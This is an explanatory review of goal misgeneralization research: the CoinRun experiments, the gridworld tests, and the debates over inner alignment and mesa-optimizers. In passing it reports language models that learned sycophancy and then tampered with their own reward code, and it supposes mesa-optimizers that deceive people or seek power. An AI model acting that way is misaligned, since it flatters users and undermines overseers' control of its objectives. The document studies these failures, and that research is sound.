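# Goal misgeneralization in the laboratory: experiments in which AI agents learn a proxy goal

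## What goal misgeneralization is and how it differs from other failures

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system learns from a correct measure of success, does well in training, and then competently pursues a different goal when its circumstances change. Much of the experimental work on it uses small video games. The best-known case is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent (the learning system that plays) starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

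Nothing was wrong with the reward. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent receives it if and only if it collects the coin. Collecting the coin is therefore the *intended goal*, which the designers wanted and the agent was rewarded for achieving. Running to the right-hand end is a *proxy goal*, a different goal that earned the same reward as long as the coin lay there. Once the coin moved, reaching the end no longer meant collecting it.

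### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in CoinRun, the pixels on the screen), takes an action, and receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights. An *episode* is one play of the game, from the start until the agent reaches the coin or dies.

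Training aims to raise the expected *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode with later rewards discounted: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set γ to 0.999. At the start of an episode, a 10-point coin a hundred steps away therefore adds about 9 points to the return, which gives the agent a mild incentive to reach it quickly.

A *level* is one particular layout of the game. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a suite of games that generate their levels by algorithm, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, and each run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. During testing, the experimenters stop adjusting the policy and measure how well it performs on levels that were not used in training.

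Their training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an *actor-critic* method. It trains two networks together, on top of shared layers that process the image. The actor is the policy, which chooses actions. The critic takes the same observation and estimates the reward still to come. After a stretch of play, the algorithm compares what followed each action with what the critic had predicted. It makes actions that turned out better than predicted more likely in similar situations, and those that turned out worse less likely. PPO limits how far one round of updates can change these probabilities, which keeps learning stable. The critic learns from its own prediction errors. Because the actor's training depends on the critic's estimates, a critic that put a high value on the far wall, whether or not the coin was there, would reinforce the actor's movement toward the wall.

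The CoinRun agent is never given the rule for earning reward. The training algorithm only adjusts the agent based on how much reward it collects during play. If two policies would collect the same reward in every training level, the reward gives the algorithm no basis for choosing between them.

### When the training data fit more than one goal

New levels from the same generator, with the same settings, differ from the training levels only in their details. A *distribution shift*, such as moving the coin, is a larger difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards. Distribution shifts matter because training data are often *underspecified*, meaning that several solutions fit the data but behave differently on new inputs.

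*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this in general terms. Each setting of a network's weights defines a function, which can be scored on how well it does on the training data. Misgeneralization is possible whenever two settings both score well in training but behave differently in the test. Which one training produces depends partly on chance elements such as the initial weights, which are determined by a number called the *random seed*. It also depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a model and its training method to find some solutions before others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the same point about the coin example, where the agent's behavior after the shift depends on its inductive bias.

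Shah and colleagues give a small example that doesn't involve a neural network. Alice trains a program to book her flights using examples of her past bookings. The program describes each flight by its cost, its number of stops, and whether it flies at night (1 if so, 0 if not). It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total. It learns by searching for weights that reproduce Alice's past choices. Alice strongly dislikes stops, dislikes night flights and prefers to pay less, so the intended weights for cost, stops and night are [−1, −5, −3]. The search happens to stop at [1, −5, 2], which makes the program prefer expensive flights and night flights.

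Both sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. The data consist of two bookings, and each booking yields two comparisons with flights that Alice passed over. In the first comparison the flight she took scores 7 × (−1) + 0 × (−5) + 1 × (−3) = −10 under the intended weights, against −12 for the alternative. The other totals follow in the same way:

| Flight Alice took | Flight she passed over | Totals, intended weights | Totals, learned weights |
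|---|---|---|---|
| cost 7, non-stop, night | cost 4, one stop, night | −10 against −12 | 9 against 1 |
| cost 7, non-stop, night | cost 8, one stop, day | −10 against −13 | 9 against 3 |
| cost 8, non-stop, night | cost 5, one stop, night | −11 against −13 | 10 against 2 |
| cost 8, non-stop, night | cost 7, one stop, day | −11 against −12 | 10 against 2 |

Alice's own flight scores highest in every row under either set of weights. But she took a non-stop flight both times, and every alternative had a stop. If c, s and n are the weights on cost, stops and night, the four inequalities simplify to the requirement that s not exceed 3c, n − c or n + c. A weight of −5 for stops meets all three limits for a wide range of values of c and n, both positive and negative. The examples therefore show that Alice hates stops, but we can learn very little from them about how she weighs cost or night.

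On the test flights of Shah and colleagues, the learned weights give the highest score to the option Alice actually likes least. The same error appears in a simpler choice between two non-stop flights, one by day at cost 4 and one by night at cost 8. Under the intended weights the flights score −4 and −11, so the day flight ranks first, but under the learned weights they score 4 and 10, so the expensive night flight does. If Alice's past bookings had included this choice, they would have ruled out the learned weights.

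*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) turns this idea into a definition for games. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than a set margin. In the paper's example, a mouse should find the cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to go to the corner. A level is not distinguishing if the cheese is in the corner or on the only path to it, because a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese anyway, so training on that level never penalizes the proxy. According to the paper, the risk of goal misgeneralization is greatest when distinguishing levels are very rare in training and very common afterwards.

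### Two working definitions

Langosco and colleagues say goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy earns low reward in the changed environment but still acts in a goal-directed way. To test for goal-directedness, they ask whether the policy's path is more probable if a goal-seeking agent produced it than if a rule without a goal did. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, and for CoinRun they rely on observing the agent's behavior.

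Shah and colleagues' definition adds a requirement. In the test setting, the system must be able to pursue the intended goal but fail to do so, and its behaviour must be consistent with some other goal. Because an unused ability does not show in behaviour, they test for it with *quick tuning*. A model is capable of a task in a given setting if someone can quickly adjust it to do the task well there, compared with the effort of training a model from scratch. The adjustment may be a reworded prompt for a language model, or brief further training on a little data for other networks. If brief training on levels with scattered coins were enough to make the CoinRun agent fetch them, the agent would have had the ability all along.

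For the flight-booking program, Shah and colleagues count changing the three weights by hand as quick tuning. The program is therefore capable of choosing as Alice would, with the weights [−1, −5, −3], and of always choosing the most expensive flight, with [1, 0, 0]. It is not capable of finding the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. Its error over Alice's flights is goal misgeneralization because it was capable of choosing as she would but used other weights.

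Shah and colleagues call a system's behaviour *consistent with a goal* if the system performs the corresponding task well without any tuning. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals. During training, it is consistent with both the intended goal and the proxy goal, but after the shift it is consistent only with the proxy goal. The definition does not require the system to have an inner representation of a goal or to desire anything. It borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats a system as having goals when that makes sense of its behaviour.

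The two definitions will usually agree about the game-playing agents. They can disagree about an agent that heads purposefully for the wrong place because it cannot recognize the right one. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability unless a little tuning fixed it. It is unclear how much tuning they would allow, since they don't put a number on "quickly", and they describe their account of capability as provisional.

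The definitions also differ in scope. Shah and colleagues apply theirs to any learning system, including image classifiers. In one of their examples, every training photograph of a wolf had snow in it, and the classifier learned to label images with snow "wolf" and all others "husky". They interpret this as the proxy goal of detecting snow. Langosco and colleagues are more reserved about such cases. They argue that capabilities and goals are hard to separate in a system that only labels inputs, whereas in reinforcement learning the separation corresponds roughly to knowing how the environment works and knowing what earns reward. Their caution seems right, because saying that the classifier has a goal of finding snow adds little to saying that it relies on snow, while a CoinRun agent has to choose many moves well to reach its destination.

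Because both definitions rest on behaviour, any description of an agent's proxy goal is always a hypothesis. Weights of [0.999, −5, 2] would result in the same test flight booking as [1, −5, 2]. A CoinRun agent that ends up at the right-hand wall may be trying to move right or trying to reach the wall. It may even have no overall goal and instead follow *contextual heuristics*, which are learned rules of action triggered by particular features of the situation. Langosco and colleagues accept a demonstration if at least one plausible proxy goal fits the agent's behaviour.

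### Capability failure

Most research on how reinforcement learning agents perform in new situations has studied a simpler problem, *capability failure*, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible. In CoinRun, this means the agent dies or gets stuck.

A single trained agent can show both kinds of failure. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. It learned to do this alongside an expert partner who knows the order. When the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map. When they leave its view alone but substitute a partner who visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully crosses the terrain behind this partner and collects repeated penalties. The agent scores much lower in the second case. Following the wrong partner brings a heavily negative total, whereas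 standing still or wandering at random would usually bring 0 or 1.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incapable agent is dangerous only because it may cause accidents. The remedies also differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward for those results. If the reward model is systematically biased, improving the prediction model can lead to worse results, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. Methods that normally improve generalization may therefore fail to help, or do harm.

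### Specification gaming

The other neighbouring failure, specification gaming, starts with the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming* (2020), define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. For example, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. A student who copies someone else's homework gets the mark without learning the material.

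The CoinRun failure would have been specification gaming if the designers had rewarded the agent for distance covered to the right, assuming that the coin would always be there. An agent that ran past a relocated coin would then have earned full reward, and the fault would have been in the reward function. The actual agent also runs past the coin, but it misses the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by the model's score on its reward function, which is high in specification gaming and low in goal misgeneralization.

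Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives: the one the designers intend, the one they write down and train with, and the one that best describes what the system does. In specification gaming, also called outer misalignment, the written objective differs from the intended one, and designers can fix this by correcting the reward. In goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment, the system's behavior fits a different objective from the one it was trained with. Fixing that requires another kind of change, such as different training situations or a different inductive bias.

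Applying the distinction requires knowing what the training feedback was, which is often uncertain outside the laboratory. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected at first that the tuning had included few harmful questions, so that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, and may have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues do not settle which explanation is correct.

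The failures can also occur together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites language models whose training environments allowed minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. Some of these models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward function. The models learned the first habit from a flawed reward, then generalized it to a different kind of situation.

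### Two necessary conditions

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust abilities. An agent that trains on too few levels tends to memorize sequences of actions that stop working under a distribution shift, which results in capability failure. Second, a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal in training but not after the shift. The agent did well in training, so whatever goal its behaviour fits must have correlated with reward there. If that correlation had held after the shift, the reward would not have dropped.

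The two conditions together do not guarantee the failure. CoinRun meets both, but an agent could still have learned to fetch the coin, since doing so also earns full reward in training. Which goal an agent learns depends mostly on inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because the agent achieves it more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected for reproductive fitness and produced humans who care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. The comparison illustrates the idea but does not help predict which proxy a given network will learn.

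The conditions for goal misgeneralization are common, because almost every real-world task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Varied training can distinguish the intended goal from a proxy only if it varies the feature that separates them. The CoinRun agent learned robust skills from 100,000 different layouts, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. Shah and colleagues see the main difficulty as anticipating which features will need to vary before a system is put into use.

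## The first toy environments, 2017 to 2020

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small environments, each built around one safety problem. A *gridworld* is a board of cells, here at most ten by ten, on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Every environment has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a hidden performance function, which scores what the designers want. Leike and colleagues call the problem one of specification if the two functions differ, and one of robustness if they are identical, since the reward is then correct and the agent fails despite it.

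### The lava world

Lava world, the environment for distributional shift, is a robustness problem. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge to reach a goal cell. It earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The layout stays the same throughout training, but in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Leike and colleagues deliberately did not vary the layout in training, because an agent that had seen many layouts would find nothing new in the test. They thought an agent could pass either by looking out for lava at each step and steering around it, or by learning a route that kept as far from the lava as the training layout allowed.

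Leike and colleagues tried Rainbow, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will lead to, and A2C, an actor-critic method like PPO. Both used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units and trained for a million steps. The researchers ran each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. On the shifted layouts, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. An agent that spends a whole episode pushing against a wall scores −100, and one that walks directly to the goal scores roughly 40, so the agents can't have reached the goal often. Leike and colleagues describe erratic behaviour, such as running straight at the lava or bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

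This was a capability failure. Running at the lava and spending a hundred steps against a wall are both what one would expect from a network trained on only one board. The run at the lava could be read as heading for the place where the bridge used to be, but the steps against the wall serve no goal. The design could hardly have revealed a proxy goal anyway, because a single training layout gives an agent little reason to learn general navigation, and the shift moves an obstacle but not the goal cell. An agent that sought the goal cell would need the same path as one that sought that spot on the board.

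Leike and colleagues also suggested that specification problems deserve more attention than robustness problems. They argued that any agent has an incentive to overcome a robustness problem, because a more robust agent collects more reward, but has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. This argument looks weaker now. It fits lava world, where an agent that met the moved bridge in further training would lose reward and adapt. But it applies less well to proxy goals, because training never penalizes a proxy that earns full reward, and the designers may have stopped training by the time the situation changes.

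Later lava experiments measured only competence. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) used various five-by-five layouts, each with one lava cell and one goal cell. It measured the share of layouts the agent solved and the share in which it ended up in the lava, and counted running out of time as an acceptable failure. The layouts contained no rival target, so nothing in them would reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal.

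*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds, without training them on the task. The prompt contained only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. On the lava level, average scores ranged from −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, against an estimated maximum of about 40. In one episode GPT-5-mini went around the lava and reached the goal. In another it moved up while still below a lava tile because it wrongly reasoned that it was in line with the gap. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this error to unstable spatial grounding, so it is again a failure of capability. Because the models had not practised on the original layout, their scores probably reflect how well they navigate an unfamiliar board more than how they respond to a change in layout.

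### Separating abilities from goals

According to Langosco and colleagues, Leike and several co-authors had by 2018 named the mismatch that lava world could not show the *reward-result gap*. The term refers to the difference between what training optimizes a model for and the goal it appears to pursue. A year later, a group working on a more specific worry explicitly distinguished this failure from a loss of ability.

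*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, concerns models that themselves optimize. Training searches through possible weights for ones that score well. The resulting network may also search, for example by comparing possible plans against some objective. Such a network is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective is the *mesa-objective*, as opposed to the *base objective* used in training. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished the problem of *outer alignment*, matching the training objective to what people want, from that of *inner alignment*, matching the model's learned objective to the training objective.

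*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) set out a framing that the group had developed while writing the report. Mikulik proposed dividing robustness into two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the base objective, where people usually treat it as a single measure of how well a system keeps working in new situations. Capability failure lies on the first axis and goal misgeneralization on the second. On this view, making a system's capabilities more robust is good only if its objective is equally robust. Mikulik suggests that people might prefer some systems to become totally confused in a new situation rather than competently pursue the wrong objective.

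Mikulik admitted that nobody knew how to measure the two axes. With one axis, researchers can compare scores on the base objective before and after the shift. A reader of *2-D Robustness* proposed inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour after the shift, training a new system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needed to perform as well as the original. Another reader doubted that the two axes could be separated at all. If a robot plans badly and an observer assumes that it plans perfectly, the observer will infer the wrong reward function and mistake incompetence for a wrong goal. The reply was that observers usually have more evidence than behaviour alone, and can experiment by fine-tuning or prompting the system. Shah and colleagues' quick-tuning test, described above, takes this approach.

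In 2022 Langosco and colleagues tried their test of goal-directedness on a 20-by-20 grid, a setting simple enough for the calculation to be feasible. They generated four kinds of path, and for each the test compared two possible sources: an agent that seeks some cell, and a simple rule that reacts only to the type of cell it faces. After the goal had moved, the test gave paths to its old position a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as for paths to the correct cell. It gave a probability of only about 7% to paths imitating a policy that has memorized one route and moves at random until it happens to hit that route. Since the experimenters scripted all the paths, the results validate the calculation but give little evidence about whether it would work on a trained network, whose behaviour is messier.

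### Proposals for an experiment

The first detailed proposals for such experiments date from September 2019, when Hubinger (2019) listed several in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*. In one, called "objective unidentifiability", researchers would train an agent in an environment where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives favor different behavior. The result would be positive if the agent competently pursued a proxy in the test while doing poorly on the true reward. Hubinger wanted to learn which proxies networks tend to pick up, and to have a demonstration that would persuade other researchers that the problem was real.

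Another item on the list was an experiment to test where an agent's goal is stored. The agent would see its reward from the previous step as part of its observation, and during testing the experimenters would alter the number it saw. An agent that kept pursuing the old reward would have stored the goal in its weights, while one that switched to the new reward would have learned to read the goal from its observations.

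Later that month Hubinger developed the first idea into a proposal for a maze experiment, which Langosco and colleagues cite under the year 2020. An agent would train on small mazes with a green arrow marking the end, and then face a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. Hubinger distinguished three outcomes: the agent might fail to navigate the larger maze, reach the end as intended, or reach the arrow instead. Only the last would count as a positive result.

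Hubinger worried that such an experiment could prove something trivial. If experimenters build two goals that earn identical reward in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. A convincing environment should therefore be natural enough to contain proxies that nobody planted, but simple enough that the experimenters can guess which proxies are likely and test for each. These requirements conflict, and most of the experiments that followed used planted proxies.

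Hubinger also predicted that networks would favour proxies that are easier to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of what the network observes, and that proxies requiring less planning would appear first. For example, a robot that earns reward for a clean room might have the proxy goal of sweeping as often as possible, which cleans the room as a side effect. Hubinger expected this kind of proxy to appear before one such as a full dustpan, which requires the robot to work out that cleaning the room will fill it.

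Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal and later co-wrote *Goal Misgeneralization*, was less optimistic about simple environments. He thought an agent moved to a larger maze would probably fail completely, and he preferred a realistic environment like Minecraft because machine-learning researchers would find it more convincing. He also saw little use in finding out which proxies networks tend to learn, because so many wrong goals are possible that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce one.

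One reader immediately noticed a further difficulty with Hubinger's maze, which is that it's hard to tell by looking whether the arrow or the exit is supposed to be the goal. Langosco and colleagues' corner-cheese maze, based on Hubinger's idea, reverses the roles of object and place, so that the cheese is the intended goal and the corner is the proxy. Their agent went to the corner. If the experimenters had wanted it to reach a place, as Hubinger did, the same tendency would have looked like correct generalization.

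Three days after the maze proposal, Matthew Barnett suggested a different environment, in which the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests, and picks up keys by stepping on them. If it steps on a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and both are used up. Only opening a chest earns reward. In training, chests are plentiful and keys scarce. Barnett predicted that the agent would learn to collect as many keys as possible, because it would run into chests along the way without looking for them. In a test with many keys and few chests, it would keep collecting keys it had no use for. He compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when it evolved and are now plentiful.

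Barnett was more specific than Hubinger about what would count as evidence. He proposed testing the agent in a maze much larger than any in training, so that moving around it comfortably would demonstrate ability. An agent that collected many keys there but opened few or no chests would have shown the failure. He also proposed writing two comparison agents by hand, one that collects keys optimally and one that opens chests optimally, and checking which the trained agent resembled. The comparison helps because any agent must pick up some keys to open chests, so a count of keys alone can't distinguish a key collector from a clumsy chest opener.

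A reader pointed out that the result might depend on how much of the map the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole map could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which still works when keys are plentiful. If it saw only the five-by-five block of cells around it, it would do better in training by taking every key it came across, but that habit would hurt its performance once keys were plentiful. When Langosco and colleagues later ran a version of the game, their agent did prioritize keys.

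### Changing terms

*Inner alignment* soon had two meanings. Hubinger's maze proposal used it for any case in which an agent's abilities carried over to a new situation but its objective did not, while the 2019 report used it only for mesa-optimizers. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger kept the narrow meaning and called the broad one *objective robustness*.

The new definition starts from an agent's *behavioural objective*, roughly the objective that an ideal observer would infer from everything the agent does. An agent is *objective robust* if acting optimally on its behavioural objective would also be acceptable under the base objective. It is *capability robust* if it still does well on its behavioural objective in new situations, whatever that objective is. The CoinRun agent is capability robust but not objective robust.

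One reviewer of Hubinger's post found the definitions confusing without mathematics, and asked what it could mean to infer an objective perfectly from behaviour. A newsletter writer commenting on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* preferred not to separate the two kinds of robustness, because he or she expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between them. This expectation may well hold for tasks where more data bring more variety, but it is less plausible where every additional training example fits both the proxy and the intended goal, as in CoinRun.

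In an earlier public version of their paper, Langosco and colleagues called the phenomenon *objective robustness failure*. They switched to Shah's proposed term, *goal misgeneralization*, partly to avoid confusion with a misspecified reward and partly to keep the field from having two names for one phenomenon.

### Proxy goals without learned search

The change of name also weakened the link to mesa-optimization. In his maze proposal, Hubinger assumed that a model must search internally to have an objective that could fail to generalize. He therefore called for an architecture that could learn a search algorithm, and one suggestion in the earlier list was to build an optimization procedure into the network as a layer. Shah disagreed, arguing that a network can learn rules of thumb that work well in new situations without involving anything like search, and that an observer can still describe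 its behaviour as pursuing a goal.

Langosco and colleagues agree with Shah. Their definition is based on behaviour, so many different mechanisms could meet it. A policy can cross a CoinRun level capably by pressing right and jumping at obstacles, without comparing any plans. Their agents were feedforward networks with no memory and no built-in search procedure, which shows that the failure can appear without the special architecture Hubinger had expected to need. The networks may still have performed some search, since the experiments did not look for it.

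Mesa-optimization also does not always produce goal misgeneralization. A network may search for ways to achieve exactly the objective it was trained on. It could still cause trouble through the means it chooses. For example, a system trained to predict events might influence them to make its predictions come true. Langosco and colleagues add that a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power even without a distribution shift from training.

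The disagreement is partly about definitions. Langosco and colleagues concede that if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough, misaligned mesa-optimization and goal misgeneralization may be the same thing. One reader of Barnett's proposal doubted that collecting keys would prove that a mesa-optimizer existed. Another replied that the risk comes from abilities that generalize while the objective does not, whatever happens inside the network. That is right about the failure itself, but search could still affect how bad the failure gets, because a system that compares plans can find new ways to reach a wrong goal, while one that follows learned rules is limited to what those rules produce. A newsletter reviewer of *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* welcomed the proposed tests but doubted that 2019 techniques could produce learned search powerful enough to represent the worst cases.

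## CoinRun: an agent that runs to the end of the level instead of fetching the coin

Langosco and colleagues produced their best-known case of goal misgeneralization with CoinRun, a game already used to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have not seen. Its standard version always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so the experimenters did not have to plant a proxy in the training levels and only had to move the coin after training. This partly meets Hubinger's wish for an environment whose proxies nobody had built in on purpose.

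### The game and the test

A CoinRun level scrolls sideways as the agent moves. It contains walls, platforms, boxes to land on, stationary buzzsaws, enemies that walk left and right, and chasms with lava at the bottom. The agent can move left or right, jump, jump diagonally, step down from a box or do nothing. An episode ends when the agent touches a hazard, touches the coin or reaches 1,000 steps. Touching the coin earns 10 points and every other outcome earns 0, so an agent with an average reward of 6 got the coin in 60% of its episodes.

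Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained an agent for about 2 billion steps, after which it failed only about 1 level in 200. It chose each action from a single 64-by-64-pixel image centred on the agent, with no memory of earlier images. The agents of Langosco and colleagues also had no memory, so they could not respond to a coin that had scrolled out of view.

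In training, the coin was always next to the right-hand wall and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never reached the end of a level without finding a coin there. In the test levels, the coin was at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent generally ran or jumped past it, and Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several random seeds.

Reaching the end without the coin does not finish the level, so the agent has to keep playing. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) retrained an agent in the same way and show it repeatedly jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin is visible just behind the agent. This is stronger evidence that the agent isn't pursuing the coin than skipping it mid-run would be. An agent that preferred the coin but skipped it because it was in a hurry, or because the coin was awkward to reach from a jump,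 would have turned round at the wall, where it had nothing else left to do.

Shah and colleagues say that the videos on their companion website, in which an agent runs past the coin, are cherry-picked. The videos therefore can't show how often the agent ignores the coin, which has to be counted over many runs.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will bump into some coins on the way. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but that figure means little without knowing how often an agent with no interest in the coin would get it anyway. Short retellings tend to leave out these accidental pickups. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, for example, says only that the agent ignores the coin and goes to the end.

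Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it, and compared this with how often their agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Even the agent trained only with coins at the end missed them somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, a gap they report but don't explain.

One possible explanation is that the coin attracts the agent weakly. Another is the way episodes are counted. An episode counts as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so an agent that dies halfway lowers the rate even if it never collected the coin. Some of the gap could come from those deaths unless the baseline leaves out the same episodes.

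Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the experiment and tested more directly whether the agents were pursuing the coin. They trained agents with ten random seeds, kept the best-scoring version from each run and tested it on 1,000 episodes. They then repeated the test with the coins invisible but still collectable. If the agents had been steering towards coins they saw, this should have lowered their reward, but the rewards were nearly identical. Shah and colleagues conclude that their agents got coins by running into them at random on the way to the end.

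This is the better test of the two, because the same network plays both versions and only the sight of the coin differs. But it still compares averages, so if the coin drew the agent towards it in some levels and into a buzzsaw in others, the two effects could cancel out. Shah and colleagues also trained their agents differently from the originals, using V-MPO, another algorithm that trains a policy alongside a value estimate, and a network with a memory. They placed coins differently too, choosing a horizontal position and letting the coin drop until it landed on something solid. The two results could both be right about their own agents. Both imply that seeing the coin has little influence on where the agent goes, but "ignores the coin entirely" is a safer description of DeepMind's agents than of the original ones.

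Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, a script that picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points less than the trained agent. If the script faced as many levels as the agent did, chance differences between levels would explain less than one point of the gap. But the script also runs into lava and monsters that a trained agent has learned to avoid, and an agent that survives longer passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could plausibly explain the whole gap. Making the coin invisible separates skill from interest in the coin, which a scripted baseline can't do.

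Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the agent's goal. They used a proprietary algorithm called ACE, which looks for different reward functions compatible with the same training data. Using images collected without any reward from 50 test levels, ACE produced two candidates. One rewarded reaching the right-hand end and the other rewarded getting the coin. One bit of human feedback identified the correct one. The agent then trained on that reward for 100,000 steps in levels with scattered coins, after which it got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. It also turned back for the coin in the scene where the standard agent had kept jumping at the wall.

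Armstrong and colleagues were testing a method they advocate, so the comparison deserves some caution, but it is relevant to whether the original agent could fetch misplaced coins. Training for 100,000 steps is a two-thousandth of the 200 million that the standard agent received. If so little training is enough, the failure passes the quick-tuning test of Shah and colleagues and also counts as goal misgeneralization under their stricter definition.

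### What the critic values

It is hard to tell from the counts what the agent is pursuing instead of the coin. Running to the end is consistent with at least two proxy goals, moving right and reaching the wall. One part of the agent may also have learned to value coins while another part did not, which experimenters can check by examining the critic and the actor separately.

Since the coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, the critic's estimate amounts to the probability that the agent will complete the level, with a small discount for delay. Hilton and colleagues studied this estimate with *attribution*, a family of techniques that estimate how much each part of an image contributed to a network's output. They found a pattern of activity in the network that responded to coins, and coins seemed to raise the estimate. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step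 because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. On its own, this evidence would suggest that the agent had learned to value coins.

In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, an early account of the experiments, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) put the same published network into levels with scattered coins and found that it ran past them. Attribution also showed that the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate. In the standard levels one feature of the network had responded to coins, but in the new levels several did, and these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. Whether the network could detect a coin seemed to depend on where the coin was. This may be relevant to the yellow-brown shape that fooled it, which was next to a wall.

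jbkjr and Langosco called these results somewhat inconclusive, and a reply to their post gave a further reason for care. Jacob Hilton pointed out that his network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the modified levels came from the Procgen version, which looks slightly different. The network was therefore facing two changes at once, and the new graphics could account for some of its confusion.

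Langosco and colleagues later ran a simpler test on their own critic. They took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else, whether or not a coin was visible. The coin made no statistically significant difference at any stage. When they used attribution to see which pixels mattered at the end of the level, it highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

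So the critic had learned to predict reward from the wall. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the coin may still have had some effect on its estimates. An average over 950 images could miss an effect as small as the three-point jump Hilton and colleagues saw, especially near the end of a level, where the estimate is already close to its maximum. But a critic that had learned the intended goal would have responded strongly to a coin in the middle of a level, and this one did not.

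### A wall the agent can pass through

The actor may not share the critic's preference for the wall, because the critic's estimates shape the actor during training but play no direct part in choosing an action. In ordinary levels, an agent that seeks the wall can't be distinguished from one that moves right, because both stop at the wall.

Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable. The candidate goals then predict different behaviour:

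| Candidate goal | Coin at a random place | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | goes to the coin | goes to the coin, wherever it is |
| Get to the wall | runs to the wall | stays at the wall, or returns after passing it |
| Move right | runs to the wall | continues through the wall |

The agent reached the permeable wall 114 times and went through it every time, so the true rate is very likely above 97%. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept moving. The actor's behaviour fits a goal of moving right and the critic's estimates fit a goal of reaching the wall, but neither fits the intended goal of getting the coin.

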